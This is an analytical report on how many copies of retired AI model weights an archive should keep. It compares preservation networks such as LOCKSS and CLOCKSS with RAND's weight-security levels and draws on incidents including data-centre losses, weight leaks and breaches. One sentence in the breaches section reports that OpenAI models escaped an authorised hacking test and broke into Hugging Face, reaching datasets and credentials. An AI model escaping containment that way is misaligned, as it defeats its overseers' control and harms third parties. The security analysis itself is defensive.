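The CLOCKSS archive, a non-profit organisation that libraries and publishers run together, uses LOCKSS software and is a closer match for a weight archive than the open library network. Nobody reads its copies in normal times. It releases a journal, free to everyone, only when the journal is no longer available anywhere else. CLOCKSS's *Threats and Mitigations* lists 12 nodes at academic institutions, five in the United States and seven elsewhere, from Scotland to Japan, each with a complete copy of the archive. Smithers (2026), in *Why a distributed preservation network?*, explains that a copy in one country is exposed to that country's disasters and to changes in its laws and politics.

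Each CLOCKSS node polls the others about each unit it holds roughly every 100 days, so with 12 nodes, some copy of each unit is checked about every eight days. Over 59 days of data collection, CLOCKSS found more than 40,000 completed polls, the overwhelming majority with complete agreement. It attributes the exceptions to nodes that were still collecting new material. When auditors asked to see a repair, staff set up a five-node test network and deliberately damaged a file there, because polls on the real archive are slow and produce too many records to manage. The network kept running while the Tokyo node was down for an extended period after the Fukushima disaster.

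This is good evidence that polling works in routine use, and that a network of 12 can run without one node for a long time. We can learn little from it about resistance to attack, because it comes from normal operation. CLOCKSS also differs from the simulated network in that its membership is closed and its nodes identify one another by digital certificates, so it left out the defences against invented identities.

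CLOCKSS also has central control, and it acknowledges that the published analyses do not cover this weakness. Each host institution administers its own node, and its staff cannot access the others. But all 12 nodes install software from the same team, and the person who builds each release could hide malicious code in it. The nodes check that the team has signed each release, but that wouldn't help here. CLOCKSS writes that it is "hard to see any pro-active mitigation". Such an attack could reach every replica at once, like the common event in the earlier formula for loss.

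### Why the theft problem remains

In the LOCKSS simulations by Maniatis and colleagues, the attacker tries to change a document and has a perfect copy of the genuine one from the start. This is realistic, because every peer stores the text in readable form, so anyone who takes over a peer can read it. In the most impressive simulations, the archive survives even though the attacker holds 340 of the 1,000 replicas. If those replicas were secret weights, the attacker would have stolen them as soon as he took over the first one.

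If each replica of the weights has a 1% chance of being stolen per decade, the invented figure from the previous section, a LOCKSS-sized network of 1,000 replicas is practically certain to have at least one theft within ten years. The chance is 11% with 12 replicas, as in CLOCKSS, and 7% with seven.

LOCKSS has a narrow defence against theft. A peer sends a repair only to another peer that has proved, by a matching vote in an earlier poll, that it once held the same content, so nobody can use the protocol to obtain a first copy. *Gossip protocols* (2014), a post on Rosenthal's blog, contrasts this with systems whose members pass on what they receive to other members at random, which would be a serious problem for custodians of copyrighted material. The rule satisfied publishers because every library had already obtained the journal legitimately. It does not prevent theft by a dishonest employee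 of an existing holder.

For weights, the rule would also make it harder to replace a custodian. A new custodian has never held the file, so none of the others would send it. A library solves this by getting its first copy from the publisher, but a weight archive may have to outlive the developer. Somebody would then need the authority to make an exception, and a thief could try to impersonate or bribe that person.

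The design also avoids long-term secrets. Maniatis and colleagues quote the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie: "The secret to strong security: less reliance on secrets." They argue that secrets tend to leak over the decades, that recovering from a leak is extraordinarily difficult, and that copying and auditing, the usual methods of preservation, are effectively unavailable for secrets. Peers in their design keep secrets only for the duration of a poll. They had keys in mind, and they object to encrypting the archive because somebody would then have to preserve the key. But in a private weight archive, the two terabytes of weights are themselves a long-term secret. If secrets do tend to leak over time, polling can keep the weights intact while the chance that they are still secret falls each year.

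LOCKSS also could not easily give each library less than a readable copy. It exists to let librarians take custody of what they have bought and show it to their readers, so its designers rejected systems that split a file into partial replicas. The polls depend on full copies too, because a caller checks a vote by repeating the hash on its own copy, which works only if both libraries hold the same bytes. Custodians with different fragments of a file would need another way to check on each other.

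### What is left with four to seven holders

The 34% result does not apply to a small group. It depends on random samples from a large population, reference lists that change after every poll, and years of slow infiltration. With seven custodians, a caller invites the same six others to every poll, so it cannot reach a quorum of ten or discover new peers.

A small group loses what Rosenthal calls the "anonymity of crowds". To rig a poll, an attacker has to predict who will vote in it. This is hard in a network of 1,000 with 20 voters per poll, and it gets harder as the network grows. With only seven custodians, the attacker can learn who the voters are from a public announcement. A large network also protects librarians who hide a document that their government wants back. A few dedicated archives are easy to identify and threaten, especially if they depend on that government's cooperation.

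For this reason, Rosenthal thinks deliberate threats call for many more copies than accidental ones. A weight archive can't follow that advice without increasing the risk of theft, and its custodians would have to rely on contracts, courts and their location in different countries to withstand pressure. Each additional country also adds a government that could force a custodian to hand over the weights.

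Some protection against tampering remains. LOCKSS's *Frequently Asked Questions* page and Rosenthal both recommend at least four copies. If four custodians poll one another and require all three voters to agree, one liar causes an alarm in every poll that an honest custodian calls. An attacker must control three of the four to overwrite the remaining good copy without an alarm. With seven custodians and one dissenter allowed, the others can ignore a single liar, but two liars cause alarms, and an attacker must control five custodians to overwrite a good copy unnoticed.

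Five out of seven is a higher threshold than 34%, but it is fixed, and an attacker who passes it needs neither luck nor twenty years of lurking. Five organisations that run the same software, or whose staff take orders from the same parent company, may all be compromised in an afternoon. In the large network, damage increases gradually with the number of subverted peers, and the slow pace of polls gives people time to react.

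A weight archive also needs votes less than the libraries did, because it can publish its hash widely. The libraries collected journals from publishers' websites by an unreliable process, and publishers did not sign their articles, so agreement among many independent copies was the best evidence that a copy was genuine. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* objects that a central store of hashes is a single point of attack, however many copies of the data exist. Publishing the hash in many places mostly avoids that problem. Giuli and colleagues would still want the custodians to compare copies as a fallback, in case someone corrupts or mishandles the stored hashes.

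The fresh challenge is still worth keeping, but LOCKSS's software would be awkward to use for it. The FAQ mentions individual files of several gigabytes, whereas a large model is terabytes in size. A poll on a two-terabyte model would take the caller about a day of computing per voter with the effort proofs of 2003. A closed group of vetted custodians can omit those proofs, as CLOCKSS omits the defences against invented identities.

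Such a group doesn't need a network. One custodian could phone the others and give each a different random number. Each would take its drive out of the vault, hash the number together with the file on a disconnected computer, and read the result back. The hashing takes about three hours. The caller repeats each calculation on its own replica, which takes another three hours per custodian, or less if it computes all the hashes in a single pass. A custodian who has lost the file can't give the right answer without help from someone who still has it. The weights never leave the custodians' premises.

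## Security experts' case for few copies

If seven custodians each keep a readable replica in a vault, they can audit one another without moving the weights, but a thief can choose which of the seven vaults to attack. Security specialists object to extra copies for that reason. They also know that the formula for theft assumes all copies are equally secure, which is rarely true. A company guards the copy it uses every day and tends to forget about its backups.

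### The weakest copy

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's main copy has a 0.1% chance of being stolen over some period and a neglected backup has a 5% chance. The chance that a thief gets the weights is about 5.1%. Spending heavily to make the main copy perfectly secure would lower that only to 5%, while deleting the backup would lower it to 0.1%. The worst-guarded copy largely determines how safe the weights are, and spending on the others does little good until that copy is secured or deleted.

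*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which most later work on the subject builds on, lists 38 ways to steal a model, grouped into nine categories. One is to take the weights from an additional, less secure copy, which RAND concludes a thief can do however good the system's other defences are. Some of these copies are made deliberately, such as backups or researchers' working copies that the security team doesn't know about or hasn't protected properly. Others are left by accident, such as snapshots from training. RAND's examples all involve data other than model weights, including a stolen laptop that held records on 17.5 million American veterans and service members.

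This is mainly an argument against neglected copies. In the example above, the poorly guarded backup multiplies the chance of theft by about fifty, while a second copy as well guarded as the first would only double it.

Good protection is hard to repeat at many sites. Each site needs its own guards and administrators, and a thief can try to bribe or threaten any of them. Rosenthal's point about replicas on a fixed budget also applies to security. If seven vaults share the money that would have protected two, each will be easier to rob.

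### How RAND reached its recommendations

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies and four had done so in the past. Six were government security specialists, six came from the wider security industry, and two studied insider threats. The researchers also reviewed academic papers, official guidance and press reports, and brought some of the experts together in workshops.

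The researchers sorted attackers into five categories, from amateurs up to the most important operations of the most capable states. Experts judged how likely an operation in each category was to succeed with each method of attack, on a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (over 80%). For bribery and similar ways of winning an insider's cooperation, amateurs scored 1, criminal groups scored 4, and the top state operations scored 5. The researchers generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored more than 1 for the attack it was meant to stop. They then revised the levels over several rounds of comments.

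The scores can't be used as the figures missing from the theft formula. They describe an average technology company with basic security, not a vault. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. Nobody estimated how often such attacks happen or how much a second copy would raise the risk. Each score is also a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

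RAND acknowledges that keeping weights intact and available matters, but it limited its study to theft and did not estimate rates of accidental loss. Its list of interviewees has no category for people who preserve data. The study is good evidence of how experienced defenders would guard a copy, but not of how many copies an archive needs to avoid losing the weights.

### What each level asks about copies

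The study's main product is a set of five security levels, one for each category of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rules on copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights, restrict access and log it |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Keep weights only on servers; prevent or search for copies that break the rules |
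| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keep weights in a small number of centrally managed places |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Keep each copy in a physically separate setup, with a hardware limit on outgoing data |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep every copy on a completely isolated network, or in a device that cannot release it |

At level 2, the summary calls it critical to bring all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on that. The detailed requirements in Appendix B are looser and accept that researchers may have untracked copies on the company's internal network, as long as every copy meets the security rules.

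At Level 3, staff can no longer make copies for themselves, and each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. No more than 20 people should be able to make a full copy. The only extra copy RAND encourages at this level is a fake one, kept on an unused server, that sets off an alarm if somebody opens it. Many of the experts thought such decoys were useless.

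None of the levels sets a maximum number of copies. Level 3 allows separate copies for training, research and public service, and level 4 allows several protected setups with a copy in each. An archive could therefore keep three or four copies at levels up to 4 if it approved each in advance and protected them all to the same standard.

The company would have more trouble placing a replica with an outsider. Under level 3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, and under level 4, no third party may ever have access to them or to the place where they are stored. Read literally, these rules prevent the company from giving a readable replica to a library or university. All the replicas would then depend on one company, the kind of shared weakness preservation specialists warn about most.

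The output limits also affect an archive. At level 4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves a protected setup over its network connections each year to about 5% of the size of the weights. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about three kilobytes a second. A hash is typically 32 bytes, so the limit would hardly affect audits. At that rate, sending a one-megabyte block to repair another replica would take about five minutes. A replica would need at most about 120 such blocks a year at the disk error rates discussed earlier.

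Replacing a whole replica over that connection would take 20 years. RAND advises developers to set their limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is, because a thief may settle for a rounded or partial copy. An archive needs every number exactly, so under those limits the replacement could take 200 years. Level 4 also restricts outside connections to simple hardware that only runs or trains the model, so even the small repairs would need an exception. In practice, somebody would have to carry a replacement replica from one site to another.

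### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the measures at level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

If the pessimists are right, the number of copies matters less against such an attacker. If each copy independently has a chance *q* of being stolen, adding a second copy raises the chance of theft by *q* × (1 − *q*). That is 25 percentage points if *q* is 50%, but only nine if *q* is 90%, because the thief would probably have succeeded with one copy anyway. Limiting copies helps most against attackers whom a good vault might or might not stop.

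Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND set separate limits for different kinds of access at level 3. Besides the 20 people who can make copies, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 may run their own programs on them through a connection that limits output.

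Limits on output caused what RAND calls a heated debate. Supporters considered them extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work. Opponents said they would seriously harm that work and wouldn't stop theft.

Much of this disagreement was about the burden on researchers and products, which an archive mostly avoids. Nobody needs a sealed drive for daily work, so only a handful of people need access. A drive with no network connection has no traffic to limit. An archive can therefore adopt some of the most contested measures more easily than the companies the experts had in mind.

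### Keys that nobody can recover

Level 5 is much harder to reconcile with preservation because it forbids any alternative way to access the weights or retrieve their encryption keys. According to Appendix B, if somebody loses the password or security key, "those data are lost forever".

The rule addresses a security weakness. Some of the experts told RAND that even well-defended systems often give a few people, for instance in operations or legal departments, emergency access to every encryption key. An attacker who compromises one of those people can bypass most defences. Removing emergency access eliminates this weakness, but then an archivist whose predecessor died without passing on the password couldn't decrypt the weights.

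A developer that loses the key to one copy of a current model may still have the model running elsewhere. But a retired model may survive only as ciphertext in the archive, and retraining would produce a different model. If all the replicas use the same key, losing it makes them all unreadable at once, like the common event in the formula for loss, so extra replicas don't help.

The wording forbids *alternative* routes to the key, so it may allow an archive to make the normal route depend on several people acting together, and to appoint more of them than it needs. The archive could then still reach the key if one person were absent, without creating an easier route for emergencies. RAND doesn't discuss this arrangement, and a strict reader might count the spare people as a retrieval system.

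Level 5 also puts security well ahead of availability. For example, nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a critical fault, even if the whole system is down. The rule is meant for outages, and an archive can tolerate a long outage. But if the fault is in the last good replica, and only outside equipment can read it, following the rule would make the weights permanently inaccessible.

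Moving a replica to another site is also difficult. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network in any form, and several people must approve each removal. The only exception for whole models is a device similar to the hardware security modules that banks use to protect keys. It would store the weights and run the model but never release the weights.

Such a device could answer questions for as long as it worked, but it would make a poor archive copy because nobody could use it to repair another replica or to move the model to newer hardware. RAND left open whether one device should be able to pass the weights to another of the same kind, an ability an archive would need. In 2024, RAND knew of no working example of such a device. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still described a "secure weight module" of this sort as a proposal and ranked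 its development eighth in importance.

### The level 5 standard and developers' own rules

RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The report's lead author, Nevo, later called for a national effort to reach it (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). A separate task force began work in March 2025. In a talk that May, Thiergart said it aimed to make level 5 possible for American AI companies within three years (*Security*, 2025). Its members include AI companies, chip suppliers, data centre operators and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

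In March 2026 the group published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to defend against attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. The standard would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data would make it impractical to steal a model over the network, even if every alarm failed.

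A company could have several enclaves in different places, but no network may connect them directly. Anything too large for the output limit would travel between them on encrypted drives or similar media. Operations on the weights would need two authorised people, at least one of them a custodian with the highest clearance. A careful archive would do something close to this anyway, keeping a few separate vaults and sending a courier when one needs a new replica.

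The draft also names availability as a goal, alongside confidentiality and integrity, but so far does little to protect it. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special chips. It adds these to a US government catalogue of security controls, but has no section on contingency planning, the part of that catalogue that deals with backups. Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to take most other controls from existing standards, but have not yet worked out in detail how those controls fit with level 5.

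One option in the draft, having AI chips erase sensitive data when they detect tampering, would be risky in an archive. This protection makes sense for a server that can reload the model from elsewhere, but if an archive used it on its last copy, a false alarm would destroy the model.

An archive must also protect the description of the model's architecture and any private software needed to run it, because these can reveal the developer's methods. In a July 2026 RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out that a valuable technique may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. They recommend limiting the number of places that hold a complete account of it. An archive could follow this advice by storing the private documentation apart from the weights, but it would then have two things to preserve, and losing either could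 leave the model unusable.

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the level 5 draft, although the task force says this doesn't mean they endorse all of it. The companies' own rules on copies are harder to determine. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models doesn't specify the number or location of the replicas. No heading in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July concerns storage or backups, so any rules on those must be in a broader chapter or an internal document.

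Secrecy about these details may be deliberate. At level 4, RAND tells companies to treat important details of how they protect their weights as sensitive, which could easily include the locations of backups. CLOCKSS, by contrast, publishes a list of the institutions that hold its 12 replicas, so anyone can judge how independent they are. A developer could publish regular proofs that it still has a retired model without revealing where it is, but the proofs wouldn't show how many replicas it has or whether the same password opens them all.

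## Recorded cases of lost archives and leaked weights

Developers rarely reveal how they store retired models, so most evidence from real accidents concerns other kinds of data. Two well-documented losses happened at a government data centre in South Korea and on a university supercomputer in Japan. The best-known leaks of weights involve models that companies had shared with outsiders.

### A government drive with one copy

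On 26 September 2025 a lithium battery exploded while workers were replacing part of the backup power supply at South Korea's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre that runs many government systems. The fire burnt 384 battery packs and took down 96 systems, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. One was G-Drive, which stored 858 terabytes of civil servants' working documents online. A week later the government judged the data difficult to recover because nobody had made a backup, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*.

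Since 2018 the government had advised its staff to save their work on G-Drive instead of their own computers. The interior ministry counted nearly 191,000 users, according to *South Korea* (2025), a reposted news report. *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* (Lee, 2025) puts the number at 750,000. RAND similarly recommends that AI developers at its second security level move stray copies onto a few monitored systems. Centralizing copies makes theft harder, but in Daejeon it left many people's only copies in one building.

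The Ministry of Personnel Management, which had required staff to keep documents only on G-Drive, was among the hardest hit. Officials looked for surviving versions on local computers, in emails and on paper, according to a summary that bil-sabab (2025) posted on Reddit. Their best hope of recovery was the scattered copies that the policy was meant to replace. Such copies would be less likely to help restore a lost weight archive, because few people keep a two-terabyte model on an office computer.

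An unnamed source quoted by Tom's Hardware said G-Drive was too large to back up. Its 858 terabytes would hold about 430 two-terabyte models, far more than any developer has retired. *Proof of retention* puts the cost of storing one model at a few hundred dollars a year, so a second copy of the whole drive might have cost a little over $100,000 a year. This is a rough estimate based on ordinary cloud prices, but at anything near that cost, size is a weak reason for not keeping a backup.

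According to TechRadar, the other 95 systems had backups, and the system whose data the fire destroyed was the only one without them. This comparison may make the backups look better than they were. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* questions the official claim that more than 60% of systems had daily backups, and reports that none of the 96 had server disaster recovery (standby machines that can take over). Partly for that reason, only 17.8% of services were back online by 4 October, though such a delay would matter much less to an archive.

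### A script that deleted old files

Kyoto University lost files in December 2021 because its supercomputer supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), issued a faulty update to a script, a small program meant to delete old log files. The Stack reported that the script instead deleted almost everything older than ten days from a large disk store. No fire or broken disk was involved. HPE accepted full responsibility.

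The deletions lasted about 43 hours, from the evening of 14 December to the early afternoon of 16 December, according to Kyoto University (2021). They affected 14 research groups, ten of which could restore their files from backups. RCR Wireless' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research* reports how much data was unrecoverable, and subtracting that from the total deleted gives the amount that the backups saved.

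| | Data | Files | Research groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 77 TB | 34 million | 14 |
| Recoverable from backups | 49 TB | 9 million | 10 |
| Lost for lack of a backup | 28 TB | 25 million | 4 |

According to RCR Wireless, only about 8 of the 28 lost terabytes were research files. The ten groups that recovered their work are the clearest example here of a second copy saving data. Their second copies survived because the script never reached them. A second copy in the same disk store would probably have been lost too.

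An archive of weights would be unusually vulnerable to this mistake. The script did not delete recent files, so researchers kept what they had worked on that week. Archived weights never change, so a rule that deletes files unchanged for ten days would delete every model in the archive. The update also came from a supplier the university trusted. CLOCKSS accepts a similar risk, because all 12 of its nodes install software from one team.

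In both accidents, the permanently lost data had no backup. The accidents are good evidence for keeping a second copy in another building, managed by separate software, but they don't show whether an archive also needs a third or a fifth.

### Weights that outsiders leaked

Meta announced a language model called LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. In early March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous forum. The files spread by torrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. CyberScoop reported that someone also asked Meta to add the link to its public page for research code.

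Meta told CyberScoop that it shares models like LLaMA with researchers to get help evaluating them. It could not recall the copies already in circulation. The leak also made LLaMA very hard to lose, because people all over the world now had copies.

The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. A model called Miqu appeared on 4chan and did so well in users' tests that people suspected Mistral had made it. In most early tests, it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, The Decoder reported. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the model, according to VentureBeat. Mistral had built it from Llama 2, a later Meta model, so that it could start work quickly with a few customers.

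The customer's copy had a watermark, a hidden mark by which Mistral could recognise it. A watermark can help a company trace a leak but can't prevent one. The weights were also quantised, or rounded to save space. Nobody can recover the original weights from the rounded ones, so the leak was not theft as defined here, though the distinction made little practical difference to the people who downloaded Miqu.

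No one has reported a break-in in either leak. Mistral's came from someone who worked for a legitimate recipient, and LLaMA's began after Meta had sent the weights to many people. Sharing weights with many people is risky even if nearly all of them are honest. If 100 researchers each have an independent 1% chance of leaking a model, the formula for theft gives a 63% chance that at least one will.

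These cases support RAND's objection to giving outsiders readable weights, but neither leak is a fair test of a few vetted custodians bound by contract. The outsiders had the models on working computers because they wanted to use them, while a custodian with a drive in a vault has no reason to load the weights. The two companies had also guarded these models rather lightly. Meta intended LLaMA for many research groups, and Mensch described Miqu as an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly".

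### Breaches in 2025 and 2026

The closest recent case to a theft of private weights happened at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered someone using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, the company reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The secrets were passwords and similar credentials.

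It is unclear what "incomplete models" means. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes incomplete weights, which could be parts of a file, while *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the weights of unfinished models, which might already work quite well. Fireworks hasn't named the models, and nothing suggests that they included an archived model from a leading developer.

A second intrusion began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The next day they went through the provider to reach those machines and more customer data. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Notion, which makes workplace software, did not hear from Fireworks until 2 November, and deleted its data from Fireworks. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have obtained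 customer data.

A developer that gives a copy of its weights to one custodian may be relying on several companies, because the custodian may rent machines from a cloud provider. A thief who breaks into the provider's systems can bypass the custodian's own defences. A contract for storing weights would need to cover the custodian's suppliers too, or require the custodian to use its own building and drives.

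Fireworks linked the attacks to a wider crime wave in which gangs steal access to AI models and resell it, leaving the victims to pay for the computing. Google's investigators found bills of more than $100,000 in one day. Gangs like these mainly want login details for models in service. They may take weights if they come across them, but they can't resell access to an archive that doesn't answer requests.

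According to ThreatDown, OpenAI models escaped an authorised internal test of their hacking ability in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a large host of AI models, where they reached internal datasets and service credentials.

The leading developers have also had lapses in protecting their own secrets, but the ones that became public did not expose weights. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* lists several. Anthropic left details of an unreleased model in a database that anyone could open, and later exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours. OpenAI accidentally let some customers select unreleased models in its coding tool, where they could send the models text but could not download them.

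Rivals can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six AI companies based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). As long as distillation works, some rivals have less reason to attempt the difficult theft of weights. But distillation requires a model that answers questions, so once a model is fully out of service, anyone who still wants its abilities has to obtain the weights.

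### A custodian that went bankrupt

Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and asked the court for permission to sell substantially all its assets. Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026) reported the company's warning that its main service would shut down completely if no buyer came forward. At that point, a promise to keep weights for as long as the company existed would have given little assurance that they would be preserved.

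On 2 December, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists "AI models" among the assets, along with the brand, the website and the apps. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete it around the end of the month, which would give the models a new owner about 80 days after the bankruptcy filing.

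The new owner, Smirks and Pangs, would have surprised anyone who had chosen Character.AI as a custodian. It was incorporated on 13 November, one day before Character.AI named it as an opening bidder. According to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026), Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

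Bankruptcy courts have reason to move quickly, because the assets lose value and the creditors want their money. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) sets out the rules for this sale, which let the company accept "higher or otherwise better offers". Bids were due less than three weeks after the court approved the rules, whereas a security team might spend six months vetting a custodian of secret weights.

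Character.AI also asked to sell its assets free of other people's claims, as far as the law allows. It is uncertain whether a promise to preserve old models would bind the buyer in such a sale. An outside custodian would be in a stronger position if it already had a copy and a written right to keep it than if it hoped to collect the files after a bankruptcy.

A court could also order the models' destruction. On 20 November a group of state attorneys general asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data from the sale, along with the models trained on it. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) supports a pause and explains that deleting private chats may not be enough, because a model can retain personal information from its training that people can sometimes extract. An archive of such a model would preserve some of that information.

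American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy any models they had built with personal data collected from children under 13 through Kurbo's programme. An order against the photo app company Everalbum covered models built with users' biometric data. These were not frontier language models, but a lawful order of this kind applies to every copy the company controls. It is therefore an example of the common event in the earlier formula for loss.

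In its announcement, Character.AI did not say how many copies of its weights exist, where they are, or whether it has kept its older models. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million, but the announcement does not specify whether the licence covers any weights. Keeping the platform running may preserve the models it currently uses, but older ones could be lost during the move without any user noticing.

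### Why the absence of known cases proves little

No public report as of early December 2026 describes the loss or theft of an archived frontier model. This is mildly reassuring about crude failures, such as a thief posting a retired Claude model on a forum, which somebody would probably notice. It is much weaker evidence about failures that leave no public trace.

The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became news because people shared the weights publicly. A government or rival company that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet. The developer might never discover the theft, since its own copy would still be there and match its hash. Fireworks found an intruder quickly, but it took more than a month to tell the public that models were involved, even with a specialist security firm investigating.

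The loss of an archived model could also go unnoticed or unreported. South Korea could not hide its fire, which disrupted the emergency telephone service, and Kyoto's researchers soon noticed that their files were missing. But nobody uses a model in cold storage, so a developer might never open its only copy of a 2023 model and discover that the file had decayed. If it did, it could keep the loss secret.

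Successes are even less likely to make the news. We only know about the ten Kyoto groups that could recover their files because four others couldn't. Companies restore damaged files from backups every week without telling anyone, so incident reports can't show how often a second copy works. They also can't show how many readable copies outsiders hold safely for every one that leaks.

Even a clean record would be weak evidence about rates of loss or theft, because few archives have existed for long. An *archive-year* is one archive kept for one year. If each archive has a chance *r* of being stolen each year, the chance of no theft in *N* archive-years is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. Statisticians often treat a rate as ruled out if it would give less than a 5% chance of the observed record. By that standard, the highest chance of theft per archive per decade consistent with a clean record is 1 − 0.05^(10/*N*).

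| Archive-years without a theft | Highest chance of theft per decade still allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 95% |
| 40 | 53% |
| 300 | 10% |
| 3,000 | 1% |

Ten developers that had each kept an archive for four years would have 40 archive-years between them, enough to reach only the second row of the table. They would need about 3,000 archive-years to support the invented figure of 1% per decade used in the earlier examples, and twice that if only half of thefts became known. The same arithmetic applies to losses.

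Regular proofs of retention could improve the evidence about losses, but no similar proof can show that a thief doesn't have a copy.

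## Encrypting every copy and guarding the key

A thief who copies an encrypted file can't read it without the key, so an archive can keep many copies of the weights as long as it protects the key. It encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key and gives the ciphertext to as many custodians as it likes. The key goes to a handful of people who don't hold the ciphertext. The usual cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the American standards agency NIST adopted in 2001. AES-256 is the version with the longest key. Smith, Tabassum and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard*, knew of only one commercial archive system that did anything more elaborate than plain AES encryption.

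Encrypting a two-terabyte model produces a file that is also about two terabytes. Custodians have to store that file on drives, audit it and repair it, but they can do this without decrypting it. The key is 32 bytes, which fits on a card as one line of 64 letters and digits.

Encryption makes careless or short-lived custodians less dangerous. Of the 40 or so organisations that would hold a five-replica archive over a century, most would leave an old drive behind. Anyone who found one of those drives, or bought a bankrupt custodian, would get only two terabytes of random-looking bytes. Encryption may also make outside custodians acceptable under RAND's third security level, which bars third-party services from access to the weights, because a library that can't decrypt its replica arguably has no such access.

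### A thief needs both parts

Suppose there are *n* replicas of the ciphertext and *m* copies of the key, and that each copy of either has the same chance *p* of failing and *q* of falling to a thief. If all these events are independent, then

chance of loss = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ) × (1 − *p*ᵐ), which is close to *p*ⁿ + *p*ᵐ

chance of theft = [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ] × [1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ]

With the invented figures used before, 10% for *p* and 1% for *q* per decade, the results are as follows.

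| Arrangement | Chance of loss | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 4 readable replicas | 0.01% | 3.9% |
| 7 ciphertexts, 1 key | 10% | 0.07% |
| 7 ciphertexts, 2 keys | 1% | 0.14% |
| 7 ciphertexts, 4 keys | 0.01% | 0.27% |
| Published ciphertext, 4 keys | 0.01% | 3.9% |

Seven copies of the ciphertext with four copies of the key are as safe from loss as four readable replicas and about fifteen times as safe from theft. Most of that advantage comes from the ciphertext being hard to get. If the archive posts the ciphertext on the internet, stealing a copy of the key is as useful as stealing a readable replica. Publishing the ciphertext would make sense only if people can keep a card with the key on it much safer than a drive in a vault.

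The thief must also have to succeed twice. If one administrator can reach both a ciphertext and a key, a single bribe is enough.

### Preserving the key

The second row of the table illustrates an objection to encryption from Maniatis and colleagues, who designed LOCKSS. Seven encrypted replicas are useless if the only key is lost, and the designers doubted that anyone could copy, audit and repair a key for decades without leaking it.

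Altman and Landau say an archive can treat the keys as a separate, small collection. Keys are so short that disk decay hardly matters, so the main danger is an event that closes several organisations at once, such as a war or a recession. They recommend keeping at least four copies of the key, administering them separately from the data, and auditing them at least once a month.

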